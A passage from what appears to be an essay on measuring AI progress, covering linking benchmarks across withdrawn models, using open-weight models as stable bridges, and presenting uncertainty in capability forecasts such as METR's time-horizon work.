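Redrawing benchmarks and refitting the Bayesian index each time would take much more computation, since a difficult fit can need up to 32,000 draws per chain. A thousand refits may not be worthwhile, especially when the least-squares version could give a usable linking error in an hour or two.

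For METR, a joint bootstrap wouldn't need more curve fits than the current one.

Evaluators should run new tests on a model before its developer withdraws it, because outsiders can't use a withdrawn model to link old tests to new ones. PISA can rescore old answers with new item parameters because it keeps pupils' responses, and AI evaluators could do the same by storing the result of every attempt. But stored results don't show how an old model would do on a new task.

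Models with downloadable weights are a partial solution, since anyone can keep a copy. They are also fairly close to the frontier. Kimi K3, one of the leading open-weight models, was about 5 points below the record in Epoch's September table, or four months behind at the current rate. Running a fixed panel of such models on every new benchmark would give the index bridging models that no company can withdraw. But a link based only on open-weight models would be biased if their strengths differ from those of the leading closed models.

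A carefully calculated interval may also make readers too confident. If they see "14 points a year, 90% interval 12 to 17", they may assume that the interval covers every source of error, including leaks and the shape of the scale. Listing each error in its own row, with "unknown" where nobody has an estimate, makes this mistake less likely. But it also makes the result harder to quote, and some readers will ignore every row except the estimate.

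A single forecast interval can hide a modeling choice that affects the result more than all the measured errors. METR's note gives the example of a model by the forecasting group AI Futures, in which one parameter sets how quickly the growth of time horizons accelerates. Changing it can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated AI programmer from 2028 to 2050, and according to the note, there is little data on its value. In such a case, giving a separate forecast for each value is more honest than blending them into one range.
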